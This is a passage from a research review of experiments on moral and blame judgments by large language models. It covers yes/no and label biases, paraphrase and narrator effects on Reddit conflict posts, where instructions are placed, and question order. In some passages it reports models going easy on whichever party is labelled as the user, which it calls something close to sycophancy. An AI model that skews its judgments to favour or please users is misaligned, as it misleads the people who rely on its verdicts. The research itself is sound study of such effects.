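Huang sent about 1.35 million requests to the ten models in 23 configurations. Each request started a new conversation at temperature 1, and only the two Gemini models received a system message. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, because several Claude configurations refused to answer the two about a vet. The table shows the biases of seven configurations, of which Gemini 3 Flash used a high level of reasoning and the others used none.

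| Model | Apparent bias | From the word | From position | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
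| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" only about 5% of the time (an apparent bias of −0.91), whereas a consistent respondent would answer "yes" half the time. Printing "no" first would reduce the bias to about −0.48. When the answers were labelled A and B, the model no longer tended to reject, so the word "no" seems to matter far more than the verdict it expresses.

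The evidence for Sonnet 4.5 is incomplete, though. Huang's parser could read 96% to 98% of its answers when "yes" came first, but only 74% of the "approve" answers and 56% of the "oppose" answers when "no" came first. The comparison needs all four answers in a set, and only 43% of the planned sets were complete. The strong lean towards "no" is hard to doubt, but the estimate of how much comes from the word and how much from its position could change if the missing answers differ from the rest. The result with letters covers only 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

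GPT-5.6-Luna looks nearly unbiased on the yes-or-no questions, where the interval for its bias includes zero. When the answers were labeled A and B, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, whichever letter stood for it. It therefore often said both that it approved of an act and that it opposed the same act. Labeling the answers 1 and 2 or + and − produced almost the same result (+0.38 and +0.39), so the letters are not the cause.

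Huang describes this preference as a component that the balanced yes-or-no test leaves hidden. If so, something must cancel it when the answers are "yes" and "no", most obviously an equally strong bias towards the word "no". Luna showed no such bias in two related tests that also asked whether it approved or opposed. When the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, it had almost no preference between them (+0.02), and when they were "I do" and "I do not", it leaned towards "I do" (+0.29). The preference may instead arise only when the prompt assigns meanings to labels. In that case, the lettered format introduces the bias, and Luna's yes-or-no answers contain no hidden bias.

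Preferences for labels and positions also depended on which labels were used. Without reasoning, Opus 5 strongly favoured one of the two letters (0.32 on the same scale) but had almost no preference between 1 and 2 (0.01). Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the last option when the answers were "yes" and "no" (−0.13) and towards the first when they were + and − (+0.13). The models that Oh and Demberg tested also behaved differently when letters replaced the "Case" labels. Researchers therefore can't use a position bias measured with one pair of labels to correct answers given with another.

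The first version of Huang's paper, titled *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, reported that verdict attachment was about zero in every leading model tested. It covered Claude models, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models, but not Luna. The later version added models with a clear attachment to the affirmative verdict, and its title no longer attributes the bias to order and wording alone.

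### Are "approve" and "oppose" opposites?

Someone who is undecided about an act can truthfully say "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" These answers give b = −1, the same score as the strongest possible bias towards "no", so neutrality may look like bias on the approve/oppose test.

Huang gives several reasons to think that neutrality is not the main explanation. The models rarely stayed neutral when they could answer in their own words (see below). An undecided model should reject both statements whatever the labels are, but the pull towards "no" largely disappeared with arbitrary labels. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on about as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5, yet its word component was only +0.01.

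The best evidence comes from a further experiment that replaced the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done. For each dilemma, one question proposed the cost–benefit course and the other proposed the alternative. One of the two has to happen, so an undecided respondent has less reason to say "no" to both. But the bias toward "no" grew, from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. Both models said "no" to almost every question, so the bias that Cheung and colleagues reported also exists in newer models.

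For Luna, the same change nearly removed the preference for affirming:

| Luna, without reasoning | "Approve" or "oppose" | Whole question replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict attachment, A and B | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| Verdict attachment, + and − | +0.39 | +0.13 |
| Verdict attachment, 1 and 2 | +0.38 | +0.07 |
| Word component, "yes" and "no" | −0.03 | −0.29 |

All three remaining attachments have intervals that include zero. A lean towards "no" also appeared, which the verb swap had not produced. Random variation doesn't explain these changes, because when Huang repeated identical prompts days later, Luna's average stance moved by only 0.001, even though it gave a different answer 14% of the time. Luna's +0.42 therefore depends on how the questions were reversed. A researcher who had reversed them the other way would have reported a moderate bias towards "no".

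### Why close calls show the most bias

A model's average bias also depends on which dilemmas the researcher picks. A slight pull towards "no" can change the model's answer when it is almost evenly split between judging an act right and judging it wrong. If it leans strongly towards judging the act wrong, it will answer "no" to "approve" and "yes" to "oppose" despite the pull.

Huang represents this with a logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

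p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma according to its graded ratings. The susceptibility m measures how far the form of the question shifts the model along the stance axis, with negative values for shifts towards "no". The parameter s measures how gradually the verdict changes as the stance changes. Huang calls s decisiveness, although a small s means a decisive model, which switches abruptly from "against" to "for" near θ = 0.

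For the word component in Opus 5 without reasoning, the fitted values were m = −0.23 and s = 0.22. They give these predictions:

| Stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 (firmly against) | 0.006 | 0.045 | −0.04 |
| 0 (torn) | 0.260 | 0.740 | −0.48 |
| +0.7 (fairly firmly in favour) | 0.894 | 0.986 | −0.09 |

The same susceptibility produces a bias 12 times as large on the dilemma where the model's answers are divided as on the one where they are firmly against the act. A study that uses clear-cut cases could therefore find almost no bias in a model that is easily swayed on contested cases. The conflicts over blame that people bring to chatbots probably include many contested cases.

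The curve also shows that an average bias near zero can have different causes. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near its point of indifference, so its low average is weak evidence of how it would handle close calls. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had 17 of 18 near that point and still showed almost no bias, with a fitted m of −0.03 for the word component. This is much better evidence of robustness, though the interval from −0.12 to +0.09 is also consistent with a modest effect. The result applies only to the labels "yes" and "no"; with A and B, the same configuration had a verdict attachment of +0.22.

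Decisiveness differs from temperature. All the models ran at temperature 1, but their fitted values of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. Huang could read the token probabilities of two smaller open-weight models. Their sampling matched a temperature of about 1, but s was below 0.3 and fell by about half when the models reasoned.

To test the curve, Huang used Haiku 4.5's fitted values to predict its bias on ten new dilemmas before looking at any of its yes-or-no answers to them. The alternative prediction was that the average from the old dilemmas would hold for the new ones.

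| Component | Old average | Curve's prediction | Observed on new dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The curve's predictions were more accurate for the word, while the old average was more accurate for position. For individual dilemmas, the curve's predictions were weak, correlating with the observed answers at 0.20 and 0.39. The curve therefore explains why bias should depend on how contested a dilemma is, but researchers can't yet use it to determine how much to correct a particular verdict.

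### What reasoning repaired

Reasoning before the answer reduced the largest biases, but models did not always reason when requested to. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of requests and Sonnet 5 used none on 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven tokens. In a study, these settings would have been nearly identical to a condition with no reasoning.

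Each cell in the next table gives the bias without reasoning and then with it. When the models reasoned, they typically used between 65 reasoning tokens (Luna) and 656 (Sonnet 4.6).

| Model | Apparent bias | From the word | From position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.22 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 → −0.42 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 → −0.04 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 |
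| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.01 → +0.10 | +0.01 → +0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 → −0.09 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 |

In Sonnet 4.6, reasoning almost eliminated the position bias but left the pull towards the word "no" in place. GPT-5.4-mini became more biased, this time towards "yes", and its bias was even larger at the low setting (+0.19). Luna's yes-or-no answers hardly changed, but its verdict attachment with A and B fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Measuring only the yes-or-no bias would therefore have missed the effect of reasoning on Luna.

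Two complications affect the Sonnet 4.6 result. The parser initially rejected 2,400 of the 6,912 answers in the reasoning condition, nearly all because the model had put its answer in bold with a full stop inside the markers. After Huang recovered these answers, the position bias was still close to zero and the word bias was −0.11. The reasoning condition also ran about two weeks after the others, and Sonnet 4.6's behavior changed over time. Between June and August, a related measure of its order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's identifier stayed the same. Its overall yes-or-no bias remained at −0.27. The seven-week change in the order effect is smaller than the reduction of 0.11 to 0.13 in the position bias, so drift is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

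The fitted curves suggest that reasoning may reduce the bias least on dilemmas where the model's stance is close to neutral. In Haiku 4.5, reasoning reduced the susceptibility for the word from −0.42 to −0.17, but s also fell, from 0.38 to 0.14. With these values, the predicted bias at a stance of +0.4 shrinks from −0.41 without reasoning to −0.15 with it. At a stance of 0, the predicted bias is −0.50 without reasoning and −0.54 with it. On these figures, reasoning narrows the range of dilemmas where the word "no" can change the verdict, but doesn't weaken its effect on a balanced one. The estimate with reasoning is imprecise because most of the verdicts in that condition were nearly unanimous.

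### Decisions stated in words

To avoid any effect of answer labels, Huang asked 21 of the 23 configurations to state in their own words the single course of action they would take, without using yes, no or a letter. Two models, GPT-5.5 and one from the Claude Opus family, then classified each of the 23,035 replies as choosing the cost–benefit course, choosing the alternative or committing to neither.

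This shifts interpretation from the model under test to the two models that read its replies, so the readers' reliability matters. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. GPT-5.5 was both a reader and a model under test, but agreement was almost as high (99.2%) without its replies. The readers never recorded opposite decisions in the 22,471 cases where both found a commitment, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply committed to anything. Changing the order or names of the categories did not reverse any recorded decision. Huang personally classified 120 deliberately difficult replies and reached the opposite decision from the GPT reader once and from the Opus reader never. Agreement with Huang on whether a reply committed at all was lower, and the overall match was 88% for Opus and 78% for GPT.

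Both readers found a commitment in 97.5% of the replies, so the models rarely used their freedom to hedge. But the instruction was to make a decision, so some replies may name one course of action even though the model was almost evenly divided.

Within each configuration, Huang averaged the recorded decisions on each dilemma and compared them with the stance from the graded ratings and with z, the stance from the balanced yes-or-no questions. The median correlation was 0.87 in both cases. Three rather different methods thus put the dilemmas in a similar order, which supports Huang's view that the bias enters when the model has to express its judgment through a fixed pair of answers.

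Balancing works less well when the bias is extreme. If a model says "no" to both "approve" and "oppose" on every dilemma, then p₊ is always 0, p₋ is always 1 and z is always 0, so z gives no information about the model's stance. Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning came close to this. Its written decisions correlated with z at 0.70, the lowest of all, but with its graded ratings at 0.84. For such a model, changing the answer format recovers more information than asking yes/no questions both ways.

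### How steady are the underlying judgments?

These results suggest that the models' moral judgments may be steadier than their yes-or-no answers. Changing one verb could reverse Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no answers, but its ratings varied little between equivalent forms and mostly matched its answers about what it would do.

In every configuration, the ratings covered at least two thirds of the stance axis, from acts the model firmly rejected to acts it firmly supported. With that much spread, methods can correlate at 0.87 and still disagree about the dilemmas in the middle, where a change of wording is most likely to change the answer. The written decisions could also favour the cost–benefit course consistently more than the ratings do without lowering the correlation.

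The dilemmas come from published psychology materials based on historical events and may have been in the models' training data. A model trained on discussions of a dilemma could give steady ratings because it memorized a common answer. Huang also kept the text of every story fixed, so the findings are about the form of the question and do not show how rewording a story would affect judgments.

Each comparison rests on at most 18 dilemmas, and some stories appear in two versions, so there are fewer than 18 independent situations. In Huang's simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time on average. Effects of a few hundredths therefore deserve little weight, but the large biases in the Claude models are several times the width of their uncertainty, so this problem doesn't undermine them. After a correction for the number of tests, 20 of the 23 configurations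 still had at least one clear bias.

Huang's study has no human answers to its crossed questions. Its human data come from Cheung and colleagues, whose participants answered ordinary yes-or-no questions about the same stories. People might also say "no" to both "approve" and "oppose", or make mistakes when "A" means no and "B" means yes. Without human answers to the crossed questions, a researcher can show that a model contradicts itself, but not that it does so more than people would under the same instructions.

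The lack of human answers would matter even more for blame, because blame questions have no exact opposites. Someone who thinks Billy was partly at fault for the broken merry-go-round horse could reasonably answer "no" to both "Is Billy to blame?" and "Is Billy blameless?" A b of −1 on that pair could reflect a bias towards "no" or an accurate report of partial blame. Comparing the answers with a graded blame rating and with people's answers to both questions would help to distinguish the two.

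## Experiments on paraphrase, narrator, question order and placement of instructions

In most of the experiments described so far, models judged what someone should do or whether an act was acceptable. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were part of and ask whether they were in the wrong, so altering these posts tests blame judgments directly. The largest experiment of this kind is in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva, who had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judge 2,939 posts from early 2025. The models could find the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one at fault, or reply that they needed more information.

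A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote 11 altered versions of each post, which produced another 129,156 judgments. The table shows how often a model's verdict on an altered post differed from its verdict on the original.

| Type of change | What changed in the post | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | One inessential sentence removed | 7.9% |
| Surface | One trivial detail changed, such as the time of day | 6.9% |
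| Surface | One irrelevant sentence added, such as a remark about the weather | 8.1% |
| Persuasion, against the narrator | Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% |
| Persuasion, against the narrator | Narrator reports that others disapprove | 11.6% |
| Persuasion, against the narrator | Narrator admits to having acted like this before | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, for the narrator | Narrator claims to have done nothing wrong | 11.0% |
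| Persuasion, for the narrator | Narrator reports that others approve | 9.1% |
| Persuasion, for the narrator | Narrator says the other party always acts like this | 10.6% |
| Point of view | First person, without Reddit terms | 21.3% |
| Point of view | Third person, with the narrator as "the main person" | 27.3% |

On average, 7.5% of verdicts flipped after surface edits, 10.8% after persuasion cues and 24.3% after changes to the point of view. Only the surface edits clearly should not affect the verdict, because some of the other changes, such as mentioning a history of similar behaviour, arguably add evidence. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict, but one recorded unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8.

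### Are surface edits just noise?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compare these flip rates with a noise floor of 4% to 13%, depending on the model, and conclude that surface edits change verdicts little more than repeating the prompt does. But the two rates are defined differently. A post counted towards the noise floor if three identical runs did not all give the same verdict, and it counted as a flip if a single run on the altered post differed from the majority verdict of those three.

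Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a post 95% of the time and one other verdict the rest of the time. Three runs will not all agree about 14% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from their majority only about 6% of the time. When a model gives only two different verdicts on a post, the comparable noise floor is between a third and two thirds of the published one. That would lower the average noise floor from 8.3% to roughly 3–5.5%, so the 7.5% rate for surface edits probably includes a small real effect. GPT-4.1's rate for surface edits, 7.3%, is above even its published noise floor of 3.9%.

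The persuasion cues flipped only slightly more verdicts than the surface edits, but they pushed verdicts towards blaming the narrator. Cues against the narrator caused 1,931 flips from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 601 the other way. Cues meant to help the narrator also caused more flips towards blame (1,404) than away from it (938).

### The caffeinated tea

One post shows how a claim of innocence can backfire. The narrator has often seen his girlfriend suffer severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asks him to make her some Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her into changing her mind. She feels judged and gets upset. He acknowledges that she is an adult who can make her own decisions, and ends by asking whether he was the asshole for questioning her.

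Three of the four models found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. Gemini then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", leaving the events unchanged. Three of the four models now blamed the narrator. Claude called him "paternalistic", and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive".

A sycophantic model, one that tells users what they want to hear, would have done the opposite. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-defence as a reason to doubt the narrator's credibility. But the edit also removed a question that expressed doubt, and the models may have responded to its removal rather than to the new claim. People might respond the same way, but the study has no human verdicts on the altered posts.

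The tea case is also far from typical. Verdicts on this post flipped 26 times across the study, and 24 of those flips moved the narrator from cleared to blamed. Over all posts, claiming innocence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points.

### Which verdicts flip most

The most common first verdict on the tea post was "no one at fault", which the paper describes as the least stable verdict. The paper gives this verdict's flip rate as 30.2% in its discussion of the tea case but 54.0% in the main results, and the appendices do not explain the difference.

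The higher figure is one of four: 54.0% for "no one at fault", 50.6% for "all at fault", 29.8% for "self at fault" and 8.9% for "other at fault". These cannot be average flip rates over all 11 changes, because the overall rate would then be at least 18%, and it was 12.4%. The 18% follows because "other at fault" made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, so 8.9% of those and at least 29.8% of the rest would have flipped, ignoring the rare posts without a verdict.

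The 29.8% for "self at fault" also conflicts with the paper's breakdown, which gives about 9% for surface edits and persuasion cues and 42.3% for changes to the point of view. The average across the nine surface and persuasion changes and the two point-of-view changes is about 15%. The 30.2% for "no one at fault" is therefore more plausible as an overall rate than the 54.0%. Both figures are well above the average for all verdicts.

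A model was more likely to flip on posts where its answers were already inconsistent. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the main analysis, although the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. Of the flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was at fault at all, and the rest only changed whether someone else shared the blame or the innocence. Changes to whether the narrator was at fault made up 28% of flips for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen, even though the two models had similar flip rates.

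Agreement between pairs of models rose by 0.6 percentage points after the prompt changes, partly because a model that had disagreed with the others often moved towards their verdict. A high flip rate therefore doesn't imply lower agreement with people, which has to be measured separately.

### Changing who tells the story

The 24.3% flip rate for point of view only partly reflects a change of narrator, because only the third-person version changes who tells the story. The original posts are already in the first person. The "first-person" version keeps the same narrator but removes references to Reddit and ends with a question such as "Am I at fault?"

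The answer labels also changed in both versions. For the original posts, models chose from Reddit's codes, such as YTA for "You're the Asshole". For the rewritten posts, they chose from phrases such as "At_Fault" or "Main_At_Fault". Someone can be at fault for a small mistake without being an asshole, so the new labels change the question slightly. They could also help explain why verdicts shifted from blaming one party towards blaming everyone or no one, since "everyone at fault" is milder than Reddit's "Everyone Sucks Here".

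Most of the instability therefore also occurred when the narrator stayed the same. The third-person version flipped 6 points more of the verdicts than the first-person one. This difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of changing the narrator, because the two versions may have flipped different posts. A cleaner test would keep the labels fixed and change only the narrator.

Farzi, Dietz and Carton, in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, came much closer to this by changing a single name. They used arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack, and replaced one editor's username with "Me" wherever it labelled a speaker or an answer option, leaving the messages unchanged. Four models answered three questions: whether the conversation ended in an attack, who made the attack, and, closest to a question about blame, whose behaviour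 was "more problematic".

The table gives the percentage of answers that named the attacker or, for the question about whether there was an attack, were "yes". In half of the tests, the researchers hid the final message, which contained the attack.

| Question | Final message | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | shown | 66.7 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
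| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | hidden | 48.2 | 38.3 | 54.8 |
| Who made the attack? | shown | 78.5 | 72.0 | 78.5 |
| Who made the attack? | hidden | 46.3 | 40.0 | 48.5 |
| Was there an attack? | shown | 75.8 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Was there an attack? | hidden | 29.7 | 29.9 | 29.4 |

Depending on who was "Me", blame for the attacker varied by 12.0 points when the attack was shown and 16.5 points when it was hidden, but detection of the attack varied by only about one point. Failure to notice the attack does not explain the effect on blame. Even when models had correctly detected a visible attack, they named the attacker as more problematic less often if the attacker was "Me" (57.7%) than with usernames (67.7%).

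The question about problematic behaviour has no correct answer, since the person who made the final attack may not have behaved worst overall. This doesn't weaken the comparison between versions, because they all used the same conversation.

The full range of 12.0 to 16.5 points somewhat overstates the bias in favour of "Me". If only two people are talking and "Me" is not the attacker, a model that avoids blaming "Me" will name the attacker by elimination. When models were asked who made a visible attack, renaming another speaker "Me" raised accuracy by 13.1 points in two-person conversations but lowered it by 0.7 points in six-person conversations. The drop in accuracy when the attacker is renamed "Me" is a better measure of the bias on the blame question. It was 8.2 points with the attack shown and 9.9 with it hidden.

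The models behind that average differed widely, so a study of only one could have found almost no effect. When the attack was shown, blame for the attacker fell by 19.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.2 in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 3.1 in Mistral-7B and 2.1 in gpt-4.1-mini.

Farzi and colleagues attribute the effect to something close to sycophancy. Their explanation and the tea result can both hold, because the two studies changed different things. The tea narrator was "I" in both versions, and the edit changed what he said about himself. Using "Me" suggests that one of the speakers is the person asking, but adds no claim of innocence. Models could favour the user's side in a quarrel and still judge a user more harshly for sounding self-righteous.

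### Where the instructions go, and when the explanation comes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the text fixed and changed the protocol, meaning the way they asked for a verdict. Their standard prompt put the instructions and the post in the user message and asked for a verdict followed by a one-paragraph explanation. They tested three alternatives:

- Explanation first: the model writes its paragraph before giving the verdict.
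- System message: the instructions move to the system message, and the user message contains only the post.
- No instructions: the model receives only the post, and another model assigns its reply to one of the five verdicts.

They conclude that "protocol choices dominate all other factors". The next table compares the flip rates for the three protocols with those for point of view.

| Model | Point of view | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
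|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Only the results from the prompt without instructions support the claim. Putting the explanation first or moving the instructions to the system message flipped slightly fewer verdicts on average than changing the point of view. In Claude, each flipped about half as many. GPT-4.1 is the only model in which both flipped more verdicts than changing the point of view. It accounts for much of the average for the system message, which would be 17% without it.

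The samples also differed in a way that favours the claim. The rates for point of view come from the full set of posts, in which "other at fault", the most stable verdict, made up 55.6% of the original verdicts. For the protocol tests, the researchers chose 1,200 original and altered posts so that each of the four kinds of fault, including "other at fault", made up a quarter of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

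Across all four protocols, the verdict changed at least once for 40.5% of cases that began as "other at fault" and for about 80% of the rest. The overall rate would be roughly 71% if the four verdicts were equally common, and roughly 58% with the mix of verdicts in the full set. The protocol rates in the table would probably also be lower on ordinary posts.

The rates are also imprecise because the protocol columns use only the 100 unaltered posts in the sample. For the two protocols with instructions, the margin of error for a single model is about 6 to 10 points. The study reports no separate noise floor for this sample, where even identical prompts should produce more disagreement than usual.

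Moving the instructions also changed their wording. The paper calls the instructions identical, but its appendices show that the system message has shorter definitions of the verdicts. For example, only the standard prompt's definition of "no one at fault" adds that nobody needs to be held accountable. The 22.5% therefore combines the effects of placement and paraphrase.

Asking for the explanation first also changes the task, because the model can use the explanation to reach its verdict. Some of the 22.8% could therefore be improvements. The share of verdicts that blamed exactly one party was 71.0% with the standard prompt, 67.2% with the explanation first and 78.8% with the system message.

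Verdicts were only slightly more consistent with more reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three protocols that included instructions in 67.8% of cases without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. The figure was 58.6% for DeepSeek V3 and 61.3% for R1, its reasoning counterpart. Verdicts were least consistent in cases where the models' reasoning included checks of their own conclusions. Difficult cases probably cause both the checking and the inconsistency, so this does not show that checking makes verdicts less consistent.

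### Two kinds of free text

Without instructions, 55% of verdicts changed, but in the previous section, decisions in the models' own words closely matched their ratings. The results differ mainly because the two studies asked for different things.

Huang told the model to choose between two courses of action, whereas Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent only the post. The post usually contained the narrator's question, "Am I the asshole?", but no instruction to give a verdict, and many replies offered sympathy and practical advice instead. The classifier found no verdict in 21.0% of the replies to unaltered posts, compared with 0.2% when the model had to explain first and 2.0% with the system message. "Self at fault" fell from 38.2% under the standard prompt to 9.2% with the post alone. This drop does not necessarily reflect a different judgment about who was at fault, because a reply can comfort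 the narrator without assigning blame.

The Reddit replies were also much harder to classify than Huang's. Huang's two reader models had to identify which of two courses of action a reply chose, and they agreed 99.3% of the time. The Reddit replies had to fit one of five verdicts. On a validation sample that deliberately included many ambiguous replies, two people agreed with each other 67.8% of the time, and the classifier agreed with one of them 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%. The classifier found no verdict in 40% of these replies, while the two people found none in 15% to 19%. Misclassification must therefore account for some of the 55%.

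Agreement was much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. Of about 4,800 replies to the prompt without instructions, 875 (18%) reversed whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 1,235 of about 9,600 (13%) for the two other protocols together. The gap is much smaller on this question, although the comparison leaves out replies without a verdict. The percentages are rough because they assume that the paper's counts of reversals cover the whole protocol sample, as their size suggests.

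Of the 875 reversals, 775 cleared a narrator whom the model had blamed under the standard prompt, and 100 went the other way. The balanced sample contained unusually many blamed narrators, which left more room for changes in the narrator's favor, but this is unlikely to explain a ratio of nearly eight to one. Someone who pastes a conflict into a chatbot without asking for a verdict may well get a more lenient answer than a researcher who asks for one.

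The studies also use different measures. A flip rate counts every changed verdict, while Huang's correlations can stay high even if some decisions change. Neither study tested an intermediate prompt that asks "Who was at fault?" and lets the model answer in its own words. That would show whether removing the labels is enough to change the verdict or whether the request for a verdict must also be removed.

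### Asking about cause before blame

Putting the explanation first changes the order within a model's answer to one question, whereas question order concerns separate questions in the same conversation. For example, if a researcher asks whether Billy caused the merry-go-round horse to break and then how much he is to blame, the blame rating could depend on the model having answered the causal question first. There appears to be no published experiment that asks a language model both questions in both orders.

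*Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models* (Oguz, 2025) had ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each read 144 short accident reports. In a single chat about each report, the models said how to prevent similar accidents and who should do so, named the party most responsible, and rated the responsibility of six parts of the system, from government policy to equipment. Nearly 90% of the prevention suggestions were aimed at the wider safety system rather than at individual drivers. But when the models had to name the most responsible party, they chose the driver in every report about private driving and the company in 69% of reports about food delivery.

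Oguz concludes that the models adapt their analysis to what they think users want to hear. The design cannot establish this, because prevention and responsibility are different questions. Better road design might prevent a crash for which a speeding driver is still the most responsible. Some of the delivery reports also gave a reason to blame the company, such as that the driver had worked for 16 hours straight. The three questions always came in the same order, so the study can't show whether an earlier answer influenced a later one.

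Hosseini and colleagues' kidney study, described in the first section, is more relevant. The models rated fault after several responsibility questions in the same session, and the overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers asked each question on its own. This suggests that the earlier questions did not create the gap between models and people. It does not rule out smaller shifts in individual ratings, and the researchers did not test a session that began with the fault question.

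Experiments on other topics show that question order can matter a great deal. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, put 18 pairs of questions to one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, in both orders. Most came from old opinion surveys, and five were new pairs of yes-or-no judgments. For each question, Kang measured how much the probability of a given answer changed when the question came second instead of first. In 14 of the 18 pairs, the two changes added up to more than 0.3 (out of a possible 2). In one of the new pairs, the probability of "yes" to one question changed by 0.99.

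These results do not provide a typical size for order effects. The model was almost certain of most of its answers in 17 of the 18 pairs, so its answers tended either to stay the same or to reverse completely. The effect also depended on which answer was labelled A and which B. In one pair, the combined change was 1.56 with one assignment and 0.05 with the other, so an experiment that used only one assignment could have found either a very large order effect or almost none.

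Order effects in models can also differ from those in people. According to *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), people's satisfaction with their relationship and with life in general correlated at 0.67 when they rated the relationship first, and at 0.32 when they rated it second. An older GPT model did not show this pattern, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.44 respectively.

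*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolates one way an earlier question can affect a later one, which is through the model's own answer to it. Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then measured how that word changed the model's answer to a different question about chess. Across 22 open-weight models and 3,600 pairs of questions, the earlier answer influenced the later one even though nobody had asked the model to be consistent.

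Armstrong traced most of this influence to a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Suppressing that pattern left at most 17% of the effect. Models differed much more in how they used the pattern, and in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that Kang tested, changing only the system message reversed the role of the components that read the pattern. Order effects in that model may therefore predict order effects in other models poorly.

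The same method would suit cause and blame. A researcher could compare a model's blame ratings when the blame question is asked alone in a fresh conversation, when it follows a causal question that the model answers freely, and when it follows a causal "yes" or "no" that the researcher supplies. Asking about blame first would show whether that changes causal ratings too. Yu and colleagues' benchmark, which pairs responsibility and blame questions, could supply the stories, with a causal question added. People would need to answer the questions in the same orders.

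A model's causal answer could reasonably affect its blame rating. If the model answers that Billy did not cause the damage, it should not then rate him as blameworthy for it. But if it gives the same causal answer in both question orders and its blame rating still changes, consistency with the causal answer can't explain the difference.

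## Experiments with persona instructions

A persona instruction gives the model an identity to answer from, which can change its verdict even when the story, question and answer format stay the same. Researchers write these instructions in different ways. Nie and colleagues put a third-person sentence, such as "Jane Smith is a liberal activist", before the question. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, told each model that it was role-playing and then described the character. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used the system message to assign the model the role of a German survey participant of a given age and gender. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) began its prompts with a short scripted exchange in which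 the user assigns the role and the model agrees to help in a prewritten reply.

Whether a persona should change a model's ratings depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to simulate a 60-year-old Brazilian conservative needs the blame ratings to change if such people judge differently from others. The change must also have the right direction and size, and researchers can check this only against answers from such people. A researcher may instead use a persona to frame the model's own answer, for example with a role that sets its tone. Such a role adds no information about who was at fault, so a different verdict counts as instability. For either purpose, the model should give much the same rating each time it gets the same persona and question.

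### The 25 personas in MoCa

Nie and colleagues took their personas from Social Simulacra, a collection of short character descriptions for imaginary online communities. They picked the five communities most relevant to moral questions, where the descriptions were often political, and drew five personas from each. The main results cover text-davinci-003 on cause and text-davinci-002 on permissibility:

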